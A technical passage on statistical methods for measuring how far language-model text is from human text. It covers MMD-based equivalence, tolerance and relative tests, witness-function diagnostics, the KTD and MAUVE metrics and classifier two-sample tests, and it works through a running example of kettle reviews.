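The value for two random human samples belongs in the report as a check on the procedure. If it is far from what chance would produce, the team probably made a mistake in collecting or processing the texts. But it can't serve as a unit of measurement, because the unbiased estimate for samples from the same source is only noise around zero. *Open CDLM* reports 0.000002 for real text against real text and 0.017 for a standard language model that writes one token at a time. The ratio is 8,500, but another pair of human samples could have made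 it 800 or negative.

Distances between human groups that really differ are a better scale. Suppose the shop measures the following, all with the same embedding model and kernel.

| Comparison | Squared MMD | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| This year's customers and last year's | 0.0005 | 0.022 |
| The model and this year's customers | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| This shop's customers and another shop's | 0.004 | 0.063 |

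The model's reviews are about 1.4 times as far from this year's customer reviews as last year's are, and half as far as the other shop's. These are ratios of the distance, MMD. Ratios of squared MMD would be about 2 and 0.25, so the scale needs to be stated. Each human comparison also needs an interval, since an estimate of 0.0005 from a few hundred reviews could easily be due to chance. Mukherjee and Chang similarly use distances between art movements for comparison.

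The choice of groups affects how close to human a model appears. Any model looks close if its distance from human text is compared with the distance between kettle reviews and legal contracts. The team should choose groups whose differences its users already understand, and name those groups before measuring the model.

Deliberately damaged human text can provide further reference points. *Open CDLM* uses it to assess diffusion language models, which produce a text by gradually refining a noisy version of it. The best of these models had values of 0.026 to 0.028. A collection that mixed repetitive passages with passages stitched together from unrelated sources had a value of 0.029, and a collection of versions of one article with different names and numbers had a value of 0.939. These comparisons show how much damage a difference of 0.03 can represent, although texts with similar values don't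 necessarily have similar faults.

### Why values from different kernels cannot be compared

The MMD has no natural unit, because its value depends on the kernel. Ni and Huo give the extreme case of a kernel that is zero everywhere, which makes the MMD zero for every pair of distributions. Ordinary kernel choices also change the value considerably.

Suppose 10% of customers' reviews but only 5% of the model's are complaints, and the reviews are otherwise alike. If all complaints have one vector and all other reviews another, the squared MMD is

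(0.10 − 0.05)² × 2(1 − s),

where s is the kernel similarity between a complaint and another review. With an embedding for which s is 0.4, the result is 0.003. With one that places all reviews close together, so that s is 0.9, it is 0.0005. The model makes exactly the same error in both cases, but one value is six times the other.

Changing the bandwidth also changes s. If a team compares several models and sets the bandwidth to the median distance in each pooled dataset, each model gets its own kernel. The p-values remain valid, but the distances between model and human text are no longer on the same scale, so they can't be compared across models. *Open CDLM* avoids this by calibrating the kernel on a separate set of human texts and using the same kernel for every model.

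Ratios to a human comparison are easier to compare across kernels, because multiplying a kernel by a constant changes both distances by the same factor and leaves the ratio the same. Two kernels can still give conflicting ratios. For example, a style embedding might place the model further away than the other shop's customers while a semantic embedding places it closer. This disagreement would be a finding about the texts, and the team should report both ratios.

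### A curve of rejection rates

The rejection rate at different sample sizes shows how many texts someone would need to detect the difference. With 10,000 texts per side, a team can form 20 separate pairs of samples with 500 texts per side, or 100 pairs with 100 texts per side, and record how often the test rejects at each size. In the example, a normal approximation gives these rates at a significance level of 0.05.

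| Texts per side | Approximate rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20% |
| 200 | 40% |
| 500 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 2,000 | over 99% |

The rejection rate at a sample size of 1,000 is lower than a distance of seven null standard deviations might suggest, because the estimate varies about three times as much when this difference exists as it does under the null hypothesis.

Curves for human comparisons make these figures easier to interpret. If the witness values vary in proportion, a test would need roughly 1,000 texts per side for an 80% chance of separating this year's customers from last year's, about 500 for the model, and about 130 for the other shop. For random halves of the same reviews, the curve should stay near 5% at every sample size. If it climbs, something other than authorship separates the samples.

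The curve, like the distance, depends on the kernel. It also becomes less reliable near the full sample size, where the data can be divided into only one or two separate subsamples.

### Subsampling and stricter levels

Shrinking the sample until the test stops rejecting discards evidence without making the model's text any more like the customers' text. A team whose test rejects with 10,000 texts may be tempted to try 5,000, then 1,000, and to stop when the test no longer rejects. Any model can pass this way, because a permutation test at the 0.05 level can never reject with three texts per side.

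Repeated attempts at one size have the same problem. With 500 texts per side, the test in the example misses the difference 22% of the time, so a team that tries ten separate subsamples has a 92% chance of getting at least one non-rejection that it could present as a pass. Reporting the full curve avoids this because it includes every result. A fixed small size can be the right choice when the question is about that size, such as whether a moderator who sees 100 posts could tell that they came from a model. The result to report is then the rejection rate over many samples of 100.

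Lowering the significance level doesn't solve the problem either. Moving from 0.05 to one in a million raises the cut-off from about 1.6 to 4.8 null standard deviations if the null distribution is nearly normal, and from about 2 to 16 if a single direction dominates it. Since the distance in null standard deviations grows in proportion to n, using three to eight times as many texts cancels the change. In the example with 10,000 texts per side, the distance is 71 null standard deviations, far beyond even the cut-off of 16. A permutation test at the stricter level would also need at least 999,999 shuffles. Hong and colleagues repeated their analysis at the 0.01 level and rejection rates stayed high, so few of the rejections were borderline, but those rates don't measure how far the model's answers were from people's.

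A stricter significance level helps a team that runs many tests, but it doesn't separate important differences from trivial ones. To separate them, the team has to specify how large a difference it will tolerate, as equivalence and tolerance tests require.

### What a small study can rule out

A study that starts with few texts has the same weakness as one that discards texts. With 100 texts per side, the test in the example fails to reject about 80% of the time, although the difference is real.

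At this sample size, the interval ran from −0.0027 to 0.0047, so the data are compatible with a perfect match, but also with a squared MMD above 0.004, the distance between the shop's customers and another shop's. Reporting only "no significant difference (p = 0.3)" hides that second possibility. With 10,000 texts per side, the test rejects equality, but the interval's upper limit is 0.00125, well below the distance to the other shop. The larger study therefore gives much better evidence that the model is close to the customers, even though it rejects equality.

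## Testing whether two distributions are close enough

A shop can accept a model whose reviews differ slightly from those its customers write, but a test of exact equality rejects almost any model once the samples are large enough. Tests with other null hypotheses suit the shop better. A *tolerance test*, also called a robust test, checks whether the MMD is above a limit θ. An *equivalence test* checks whether the MMD is below θ, which is called the *equivalence margin* in this test. A *relative test* checks whether model A is closer to the human texts than model B, so it needs no limit.

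| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection shows | Error that the level limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | MMD is at most θ | The model is too far from the human texts | Failing an acceptable model |
| Equivalence | MMD is at least θ | The model is close enough | Passing an unacceptable model |
| Relative | A is at least as far away as B | A is closer than B | Preferring A when it isn't closer |

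A small sample makes a model more likely to pass a tolerance test, because the team assumes the model is acceptable until the data show otherwise. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, so a small sample makes the model less likely to pass. According to Liu and Gandy, equivalence testing began in drug research as a way to show that cheaper drugs work about as well as established ones.

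*Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) proposes an MMD equivalence test to check whether a forecasting model reproduces the long-run behaviour of a physical system. It also describes a rejection of equality at level α as showing that the distributions differ with probability 1 − α. This misreads the level, much as people misread p-values.

### Tolerance tests

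The bootstrap used to build the cautious confidence interval for the MMD can also test whether the MMD is within a tolerance θ. In the running example, with 1,000 reviews per side, the 95th percentile of the combined sampling error was about 0.035. A team can therefore reject the hypothesis that the MMD is at most θ when the biased estimate exceeds θ + 0.035.

Some tolerance tests use a general bound instead of a bootstrap. *Kernel Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2022) treats every distribution within a chosen MMD of a reference as acceptable, and designs tests that perform well in the worst case. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024) describes the resulting cut-off for comparing n observations with a known distribution,

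θ + √(2K/n) · (1 + √(−log α)),

where K is an upper bound on the kernel. With K = 1, n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the cut-off is θ + 0.122. The bound holds for any distribution and any sample size, but a test with such a high cut-off misses many differences.

The same work relates θ to the share of faulty reviews. Suppose a model's reviews match the customers' except for a share ε that is garbled. The model's mean embedding then lies a fraction ε of the way from the customers' mean embedding to that of the garbled text. If the kernel is never negative, the MMD between any two distributions is at most √(2K), so the model's MMD from the customers is at most ε√(2K). A Gaussian kernel has K = 1, so a limit of 0.028 tolerates any fault that affects up to about 2% of the reviews. An MMD of 0.028 doesn't show that only 2% of the reviews are faulty, because a mild fault in half of them can produce the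 same value.

### An equivalence test based on the normal curve

Chen, Meintanis and Zhu (2021), in *Testing semiparametric model-equivalence hypotheses based on the characteristic function*, built an equivalence test for whole distributions. They measured distance with characteristic functions, the Fourier transforms of the distributions, but Liu and Gandy point out that their measure is in effect an MMD. The test passes a model at the 0.05 level if

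estimated squared MMD + 1.645 × standard error ≤ θ².

Two distributions count as close enough only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the squared MMD is below the squared margin. The MMD can't be negative, so the test doesn't need the second, lower limit that equivalence tests of averages use.

Chen and colleagues assumed samples of equal size. Liu and Gandy extended the test to unequal sizes, which is useful when human texts are scarce and model texts are easy to generate. As both samples grow, the probability of passing approaches 1 for a model inside the margin, 0.05 for one exactly on it and 0 for one outside. Their theorem states the rejection inequality backwards, so their algorithm is the version to program.

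### Why small margins let too many models through

These probabilities are limits for large samples. With a finite sample and a small margin, a model exactly at the margin can pass much more than 5% of the time.

Suppose 10% of customers' reviews and 8% of the model's reviews are complaints, and the kernel records only whether a review is a complaint. The squared MMD is 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008. If θ² is also 0.0008, the model is exactly on the margin. With 1,000 reviews per side, it passes the test whenever the observed gap is below about 0.8 percentage points, which happens 16% of the time. With 10,000 per side, it still passes 8% of the time.

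This happens because the estimated standard error can be too small. When the two samples happen to look alike, the estimated witness function is nearly flat, so the standard error computed from it is close to zero. The estimated discrepancy then appears precise even though it is small only by chance.

Chen and colleagues found similar excesses in simulations with 2,000 repetitions. They drew samples from two six-dimensional normal distributions, one shifted by 2 in every coordinate, and set the margin to the true distance. With a Gaussian kernel, the test passed the pair 10.35% of the time with 100 observations per side, 7.25% with 200 and 5.85% with 300. Although the margin was not small, the bandwidth was so narrow that the average similarity within a sample was only 0.008, so the estimates depended on a few unusually close pairs of observations.

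The narrow bandwidth also removed most of the test's power. When the shift was 1.7 instead of 2, the two distributions were inside the margin, but the test with 300 observations declared them close enough only 10.9% of the time. With the kernel exp(−√d), where d is the distance between two observations, it did so every time. At these shifts, the Gaussian kernel gives almost no similarity between the two samples, so reducing the shift from 2 to 1.7 lowers the squared MMD by only about 2%. An equivalence test needs a kernel whose MMD still changes noticeably near the margin.

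### The bootstrap version and its cost

Liu and Gandy propose a second test that doesn't rely on the normal curve.

1. Compute the biased estimate of the MMD.
2. Reweight the human texts with multinomial weights minus 1, and take the length of the resulting average of their features. This imitates the distance between the sample's mean embedding and the true one.
3. Do the same for the model texts with separate weights, and add the two lengths.
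4. Repeat many times, and let η be the 95th percentile of the sums.
5. Pass the model if the estimated MMD is below θ − η.

The test relies on the triangle inequality, which implies that the true MMD is at most the observed MMD plus the errors of the human and model samples. If the true MMD is θ or more, the observed MMD can be below θ − η only if the two errors add up to more than η, which happens at most about 5% of the time.

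In the running example with 1,000 reviews per side, η is about 0.048. Even a perfect model would have a biased MMD of about 0.032, so it would usually pass only if the margin were above 0.080. Sampling error both raises the estimate and lowers the cut-off.

The triangle inequality also allows for a worst case in which the sampling errors cancel the real difference, which hardly ever happens with text vectors. In a space with many dimensions, the errors are mostly at right angles to the difference and barely shorten the observed distance. In this example, a model on the margin would practically never pass. A less cautious version could bootstrap the length of the combined error, as in the tolerance test. This reduces η from 0.048 to 0.035, and a single application of the triangle inequality justifies it.

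Liu and Gandy compared the normal-curve and bootstrap versions in simulations with a test level of 0.05 and 100 repetitions per setting. Some simulations used the MMD and others used the kernel Stein discrepancy, which requires a formula for the reference distribution and so doesn't suit human text. One set of Stein tests had 200 observations from a normal distribution, with margins equal to the discrepancy for shifts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The normal-curve version passed too many distributions near the margin, especially when the margin was small. The bootstrap version controlled this error but also passed fewer distributions that really were close.

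Their MMD tests showed the same pattern on images of handwritten digits, each a vector of 784 pixels. The reference sample was all 1s, and the other sample contained a growing share of 3s. Only the bootstrap version kept false passes under control. But in a simulation with 50 dimensions and 500 observations, both versions of the Stein test controlled false passes, and the normal-curve version had more power. With 100 repetitions, a true error rate of 5% can easily be estimated as 1% or 9%, so these simulations can reveal serious failures but not exact error rates.

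### Choosing the margin

The hardest choice is θ itself. Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the smallest margin that gives the bootstrap test a set power, usually 80%. The team names a distance θ′ at which a model should pass that often, and sets

θ = θ′ + η₉₅ + η₈₀,

where η₉₅ and η₈₀ are the 95th and 80th percentiles of the summed errors. Their experiments with this rule mostly set θ′ to zero, so that only a perfect match was sure of an 80% chance. The MMD version passed perfect matches almost every time, because its two uses of the triangle inequality make the margin larger than necessary.

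For the shop's model, whose true MMD is 0.032, the rule with θ′ = 0 gives these results.

| Texts per side | Margin θ | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | Passes almost always |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | Passes about two times in three |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | Fails almost always |

The model is the same in every row, yet it does best in the smallest study. This margin depends on how small a difference the sample can detect, not on what the shop's readers would notice or mind. With θ′ = 0, a model passes when its observed MMD is below η₈₀, a value that sampling error alone could produce. That is little better than failing to reject exact equality, the weak conclusion that equivalence tests are meant to replace. Liu and Gandy say that such margins need a more intuitive interpretation, and note that in clinical trials the margin may come from regulations.

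The rule is more useful for planning a study, because once the shop has chosen a margin of 0.063, it can solve the equation for the sample size. About 2,300 texts per side would give a perfect model at least an 80% chance of passing. A model at a distance of 0.032 would need about 9,000 per side for the same guarantee.

A margin based on the distance between human groups has a meaning outside the study. Chen and colleagues did something similar in their simulations, where they took the margin from the distance between a benchmark pair of distributions. The shop could decide that a model is unacceptable if it is as far from this year's customers as another shop's customers are. In the earlier example, that distance is 0.063, or 0.004 when squared, and it doesn't shrink when the team collects more data.

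This margin is an estimate. With 1,000 reviews from each shop, the squared distance might have a standard error of 0.0008, so its 95% interval would start at about 0.0024. A cautious team could use that lower limit, which corresponds to an MMD of 0.049. The team should also fix the kernel, including its bandwidth, before setting the margin.

A distance between human groups also does not show which faults are tolerable. If one review in 25 were gibberish, that fault alone could produce an MMD of at most 0.057, within the margin of 0.063. Customers of the other shop write no gibberish, and most buyers would mind it far more than a different mix of products. The shop therefore needs a separate limit for faults of this kind.

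### Which of two models is closer

Often a team has to choose between two models and doesn't need to decide whether either is close enough. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, test the difference between the two squared MMDs. With x for a human text, a and a′ for texts by model A, and b and b′ for texts by model B, the difference is

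E k(a, a′) − E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(x, a) + 2 E k(x, b).

The similarity between human texts cancels, because it appears in both distances.

Both estimates use the same human sample, so their errors are correlated. If the sample happens to contain too many two-word reviews, two models that write only full paragraphs will both look too far away. The variance of the difference accounts for this:

variance for A + variance for B − 2 × covariance.

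If the two estimates have a positive covariance, their difference has a smaller variance than it would if they were independent. Bounliphone and colleagues estimate both variances and the covariance from the kernel matrices, then compare the standardised difference with a normal distribution. Their p-value formula omits a factor of √m, where m is the sample size, so the variances used in it should be those of the estimates themselves.

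Suppose the shop's current model, A, has an estimated squared MMD of 0.001 and a rival, B, has 0.0022, with standard errors of about 0.0004 and 0.0006. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.4, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0006. The difference of 0.0012 is about two standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the team instead compared each model with a separate half of the human reviews, the standard error would rise to about 0.0009 and the p-value to about 0.10. Bounliphone and colleagues confirmed in simulations with normal distributions that splitting the reference sample reduces power.

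They also compared 48 image generators that differed in design. Some were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In 576 comparisons between a network trained with dropout and one trained without it, the results favored the network without dropout 360 times and the one with dropout 199 times, and were inconclusive 17 times. The networks without dropout also had a higher average likelihood on separate test images. The results more often favored networks with fewer layers in one component, although average likelihood was slightly higher with more layers. The likelihoods varied too widely for this difference to clearly contradict the test results.

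The normal approximation requires that neither model match the human distribution exactly, which is a safe assumption for language models. A significant result shows only that one model is closer than the other, and both may still be far from human writing. Song and colleagues later adapted the relative test to detect machine-written text.

The rival can also be a group of people. The shop could test whether the model is closer to this year's customers than the other shop's customers are, instead of fixing a margin at 0.063. The model's squared distance is 0.001 and the other customers' is 0.004. If the errors in these distances were uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.0009 and the p-value below 0.001. Unlike a fixed margin, this test accounts for the uncertainty in the distance between the two groups of customers.

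### Three tests on the same reviews

Suppose the shop chose the margin of 0.063 before the study, then collected 1,000 reviews per side. The unbiased squared MMD is 0.001, with a standard error of 0.00043, and the biased MMD is 0.045. The rival model is the one described above.

| Test | Rejects if | Observed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | MMD is above 0.063 + 0.035 = 0.098 | 0.045 | No evidence that the model is too far away |
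| Equivalence, normal curve | Squared MMD is below 0.004 − 0.0007 = 0.0033 | 0.001 | The model is within the margin |
| Equivalence, bootstrap | MMD is below 0.063 − 0.048 = 0.015 | 0.045 | Not shown to be within the margin |
| Relative | Difference in squared MMD is above 0.0010 | 0.0012 | The model is closer than its rival |

The tolerance result only weakly supports the model, since a model with a true MMD of 0.08 would usually get the same verdict. The two equivalence tests disagree because, at this margin and sample size, the bootstrap version can pass almost no model. The normal-curve version is more credible here than in the complaint example because an MMD at the margin would be about ten standard errors from zero. In the complaint example, a margin that far from zero would give a false-pass rate of about 6.5%. The estimate is also far below the cut-off.

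The shop should still choose one version in advance. If it wants the bootstrap version's protection, it needs more reviews. With 10,000 per side and the same unbiased estimate, the biased MMD would be 0.033 and the cut-off 0.048, so the model would pass. A test of exact equality would reject at either sample size. The pass and the rejection would both be correct, because the model's reviews do differ from the customers' reviews, but by less than the margin.

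## Finding out how the texts differ

A rejection shows that the two distributions differ, but the shop also wants to know what to fix. One model's output may be repetitive, another's may never include complaints, and a third's may occasionally be gibberish. The MMD is a single number, so it doesn't show which of these faults a model has.

### Ranking texts by the witness function

The team can score each review with the witness function, which is the review's average similarity to the other human texts minus its average similarity to the other model texts. They can then read the reviews with the highest and lowest scores.

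Suppose six reviews lie on a line and the kernel is exp(−d²).

| Review | Writer | Position | Witness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped working in days | Customer | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Dead after a week | Customer | 0 | 0.40 |
| Lovely kettle | Customer | 2 | −0.36 |
| Lovely kettle, if a little loud | Model | 2.5 | −0.31 |
| A great kettle, though the cord is short | Model | 3 | −0.66 |
| A great kettle despite its minor flaws | Model | 3.5 | −0.54 |

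"Lovely kettle", for example, has an average similarity of 0.06 to the other two customer reviews and 0.42 to the model's, so its value is −0.36.

The customers' values average 0.16 and the model's average −0.50. For any data, the difference between these averages, here 0.66, equals the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD, so the ranking shows which reviews the distance comes from. The customers' highest values belong to complaints, which the model never writes, and the model's lowest value belongs to the formula it overuses. "Lovely kettle" has a negative value because it resembles the model's reviews, even though a customer wrote it. The team should therefore sort each source's reviews separately and not use the values to guess who wrote a text.

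Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, proposed using the witness function this way. They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early kind of generative network, on images of handwritten digits. Its samples looked like digits, and it was hard to see anything systematically wrong with them. They then compared real and generated images of each digit separately and looked at the images nearest the extremes of the witness function. To check that the faults weren't peculiar to one network, they trained 1,500 of them and took one sample from each. The extremes showed consistent mistakes, such as a 5 where the network should have drawn an 8. A deeper network mostly avoided these mistakes, but some of its digits faded in and out, which the real digits at the opposite extreme did not. (In these experiments a high value marks what the model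 overproduces, the reverse of the sign used here.)

The method works less well when the vectors have many dimensions. With a Gaussian kernel, the witness function is proportional to the difference between two density estimates, which are smoothed maps of where each sample is concentrated. These estimates are very noisy in high dimensions. Lloyd and Ghahramani first reduced their images to two principal components, and repeated the reduction in every bootstrap sample to keep the test valid.

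The witness function can also miss outliers. Lloyd and Ghahramani fitted a normal distribution to 66 historical measurements of the speed of light, two of which are far from the rest. When they refitted it without those two, the MMD test on all 66 gave a p-value of about 0.5, even though the two outliers were practically impossible under the fitted distribution.

A kernel that gives the test more power usually gives a more informative ranking too. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) gives each coordinate its own bandwidth and chooses the bandwidths to maximize power. The chosen bandwidths also show which coordinates differ, which helps most when readers can interpret the coordinates. *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power* (2016) represents conference papers by weighted word counts and learns the points at which two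 groups of papers differ most. For papers on Bayesian inference and on neuroscience, the top seven word stems included "spike", "markov", "cortex" and "gibb". The coordinates of a neural embedding have no such names, so the team has to read the texts.

Readers can find a pattern in almost any twenty reviews, so it helps to mix the extreme reviews with randomly chosen ones and hide which are which. Any pattern a reader reports, such as "the model always mentions the cord", is a hypothesis that the team should check by counting mentions of the cord in reviews that nobody has read yet.

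### What a small MMD can hide

Suppose a share ε of the model's outputs comes from a faulty source R, and the rest match the human distribution P exactly. As with the garbled reviews in the discussion of tolerance tests, the model's mean embedding lies a fraction ε of the way from that of P to that of R, so

MMD²(P, Q) = ε² · MMD²(P, R).

With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD is at most 2, so a fault in 1% of outputs contributes at most 0.01² × 2 = 0.0002, however bad those outputs are.

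In the running example, with 1,000 reviews per side, this maximum is 1.4 null standard deviations, which is below the usual cut-off. Most faults contribute far less. If the faulty reviews have a squared MMD of 0.1 from the customers' reviews, they contribute 0.00001, and the team would need about 40,000 reviews per side for that to reach three null standard deviations.

The formula also applies to omissions. If a share ε of human texts belongs to a kind that the model never writes, and the model otherwise matches people, the squared MMD is ε² times the squared MMD between that kind and the rest of the human texts. *Open CDLM* points out that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's is infinite in this case, even when ε is tiny and the MMD is close to zero.

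Counting is a much better way to find rare failures. Suppose ten of the model's 1,000 reviews are gibberish and none of the customers' are. If gibberish were equally likely in both sets, the chance of all ten coming from the same set would be about 0.002. The count is therefore clear evidence of a fault that the MMD would probably miss.

Counting failures in a sample can miss rare ones. *Open CDLM* calculates that a failure that occurs in one in a thousand outputs has a 60% chance of being absent from a sample of 512. If a team finds no failures in n independent outputs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For a thousand reviews without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%, which would still allow 300 failures among 100,000 published reviews.

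### Subgroups, length, duplicates and variety

Testing a subgroup separately avoids most of the dilution. Suppose 5% of reviews from each source are about delivery, and only these differ, with a squared MMD of 0.04. Across all reviews, the squared MMD is 0.05² × 0.04 = 0.0001, or 0.7 null standard deviations with 1,000 reviews per side. Among the 50 delivery reviews from each side, it is 0.04, or about 14 null standard deviations if their similarities vary as much as those of other reviews. The squared MMD is 400 times as large, but its null standard deviation is only 20 times as large. In general, testing a subgroup that makes up a share ε of the texts multiplies the ratio of the squared MMD to its null standard deviation by 1/ε.

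*Open CDLM* recommends choosing the subgroups in advance and reporting both how often each occurs and how far apart the two sources are within it. If the model produces no delivery reviews, the team can't compute a distance for them but should still report their absence. The team should use the same rule to assign reviews from both sources to subgroups, without looking at the label, and correct for the number of tests.

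A few simple measurements explain many rejections:

- **Length.** The team should compare the whole spread of lengths, since a model that always writes four sentences can match the customers' average.
- **Duplicates.** Exact copies are easy to count, but a number added to the end of each copy brings the count to zero. A check for near-copies is therefore necessary too.
- **Repetition within a text.** The share of four-word sequences that recur in the same text reveals loops.
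- **Variety.** The average similarity within each source shows which one is narrower.

Vocabulary size is another measure of variety, but longer collections contain more distinct words, so the team has to compare samples with equal numbers of words. *Open CDLM* did this for models trained on web text. In about 705,000 words, real text had 42,590 distinct word forms and a diffusion model called ELF had 17,034. A standard language model had 47,381, more than real text, so a large vocabulary doesn't by itself show a good match.

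### Kernel Text Discrepancy

*Open CDLM* introduced the Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD) in November 2026. The KTD is an unbiased estimate of the squared MMD with a particular embedding and kernel.

The embedding comes from GPT-2-large, an older language model, which gives every token a hidden state of 1,280 numbers. KTD projects these states onto 128 fixed random directions. Along each direction, it sorts the projected values from lowest to highest, divides them into 64 equal groups, and records the average of each group. This keeps information about how much the states vary within the text, which averaging them all would lose. The result is 8,192 numbers (128 × 64) for a text of any length. KTD then appends the hidden state of the last token, scaled to length one, because that state depends on all the tokens before it.

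KTD then uses a separate set of real texts to set the kernel. It divides each of the two parts by its median distance between real texts, and weights them so that the projections account for about three quarters of the squared distance and the last state for about one quarter. The kernel is Gaussian with a bandwidth of half the median distance, so two real texts at the median distance have a similarity of e⁻² ≈ 0.14.

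To test the measure, *Open CDLM* built faulty collections from real web text, each with 1,024 texts of 1,024 tokens. The table includes two other scores. *Generative perplexity* measures how unpredictable the texts are to another language model, here GPT-2-large, and people usually read a low value as a sign of fluency. MAUVE, which the next part explains, is near 1 when two collections match and near 0 when they don't.

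| Collection | Perplexity | MAUVE | KTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 14.91 | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| One text copied 1,024 times | 6.43 | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| One article with names and numbers changed | 5.54 | 0.004 | 0.939 |
| Each text repeats its own opening | 4.62 | 0.052 | 0.246 |
| Predictable passages from unrelated texts, stitched together | 11.42 | 0.826 | 0.043 |
| Mixture of repetitive and stitched texts | 11.37 | 0.639 | 0.029 |

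Every faulty collection has better perplexity than real text. Researchers often report perplexity along with the average variety of words within each text, but copying one well-chosen passage improved both scores. *Open CDLM* proves that for any finite collection of texts of equal length, some distribution over at most three of them has exactly the same perplexity and average word variety. Both scores are averages over single texts, so they don't measure how the texts differ from one another.

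The copied text's KTD of 1.020 comes almost entirely from the similarity between its copies, which is 1. The last row shows a weakness of the MMD, which is that different faults can partly cancel. About 40% of the mixture is repetitive text. If the rest were ordinary real text, the mixture formula would give about 0.4² × 0.246 ≈ 0.039. The actual value is only 0.029, even though the other 60% is faulty too, so the two faults must move the mean embedding in partly opposite directions. Fixing only the stitching in such a model could therefore raise its KTD.

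*Open CDLM* also compared language models trained on the same web text. The autoregressive baseline writes one token at a time, and the others are diffusion models.

| Model | Perplexity | MAUVE | KTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 15.11 | 0.962 | 0.000002 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.36 | 0.932 | 0.017 |
| RePlaid, better of two samplers on KTD | 22.47 | 0.620 | 0.026 |
| LangFlow | 36.16 | 0.900 | 0.027 |
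| DUO | 77.18 | 0.855 | 0.056 |
| MDLM | 42.25 | 0.640 | 0.073 |
| ELF | 7.30 | 0.006 | 0.088 |
| FLM | 61.58 | 0.253 | 0.173 |

The autoregressive baseline is closest to real text on both KTD and MAUVE, even though its perplexity is more than twice that of real text. ELF has the lowest perplexity, but its MAUVE score is close to that of a single copied text. KTD and MAUVE agree less on the other models. For example, RePlaid and LangFlow have nearly equal KTDs but very different MAUVE scores. The comparison gives no confidence intervals for KTD, so a difference as small as 0.001 isn't enough to rank one model above another.

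Word counts help explain some of these distances. Pronouns made up 7.5% of the words in a sample of real text and 12.1% in MDLM's output, while proper nouns made up 10.9% and 6.4%. MDLM apparently writes "he" and "they" where people more often name someone, a fault that can't be identified from its KTD of 0.073.

### How MAUVE works

MAUVE compares two collections in four steps.

1. Embed all the texts. Pillutla and colleagues used GPT-2-large.
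2. Pool the vectors and sort them into clusters, 500 by default in their study of 5,000 generated texts. The share of each source's texts in each cluster gives two histograms, P for people and Q for the model.
3. Mix the histograms in every proportion, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. For each mixture, compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to R, which is large if the model writes things people don't, and from P to R, which is large if people write things the model doesn't. The mixture keeps both divergences finite when one source has no texts in a cluster.
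4. Turn each divergence into a score between 0 and 1 with exp(−5 × divergence), plot the pairs of scores as a curve, and take the area under it.

In the earlier two-category example, complaints make up 10% of the customers' reviews and 0.1% of the model's. If the mixture contains equal parts of the two histograms, the divergence to it is 0.047 from the model's histogram and 0.020 from the customers'. These values give the point (0.79, 0.90) on the curve.

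When the model never writes a rare kind of text that makes up a share ε of human text, these divergences shrink in proportion to ε, while the squared MMD shrinks in proportion to ε². MAUVE can therefore be more sensitive than the MMD to such omissions, provided the missing texts form their own cluster and the samples are large enough to estimate its share.

In the original MAUVE study, Pillutla and colleagues ranked eight combinations of GPT-2 model and sampling method. MAUVE's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with raters' judgements of which texts were more human-like, compared with 0.81 for perplexity. MAUVE's ranking hardly changed when they used another embedding model or varied the number of clusters from 100 to 5,000.

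MAUVE scores can depend heavily on the number of clusters. *Open CDLM* repeated each of 64 real texts eight times to make a collection of 512, which scored 0.68 with 16 clusters, 0.20 with 32 and 0.02 with 64. MAUVE can also be more sensitive to spacing than to the order of a text. On texts of 128 tokens, putting four blocks of each text in the wrong order barely lowered the score, from 0.960 to 0.954, but doubling the spaces between words lowered it to 0.073.

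Two random samples of real text get a MAUVE score of about 0.96 here, not 1, so MAUVE needs a human-against-human control, as the MMD does. MAUVE also has no built-in p-value, but a team can get one by shuffling the labels. The clusters come from the pooled texts, so each shuffle requires recomputing only the histograms and the area under the curve.

### Tests that train a classifier

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses a test that trains a classifier to tell the two sources apart, then measures its accuracy on new texts. If the distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than guessing, so the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in fair coin tosses.

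With 1,000 reviews from each side and half of them held out, the classifier's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points under the null hypothesis. The test rejects at the 0.05 level when accuracy exceeds about 52.6%, and an accuracy of 55% gives a p-value of about 0.0008. An accuracy of 55% is easier to explain to a shop manager than a squared MMD of 0.001, although accuracy depends on how good the classifier is.

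More training texts usually make the classifier more accurate but leave fewer to test it on. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, the test has a power of about 94% with 1,000 test texts but only 41% with 200. The MMD with a fixed kernel can use every text for testing, but the classifier learns its own features from the data. The team can also read the texts that the classifier labeled correctly with the most confidence, much as they would read the texts at the extremes of the witness function.

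Neither approach always performs better. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared tests for distinguishing between machine-learning conference papers on different topics. A small neural network had a power of 1.00 on all five pairs of topics, while the power of the full MMD test ranged from 0.88 to 1.00. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, which approach performed better depended on the data.

| Data | Accuracy test | MMD, tuned Gaussian kernel | MMD, deep kernel |
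|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated digits, 400 each | 0.65 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Particle collisions, 5,000 each | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Two sets of photographs, about 1,000 each for testing | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

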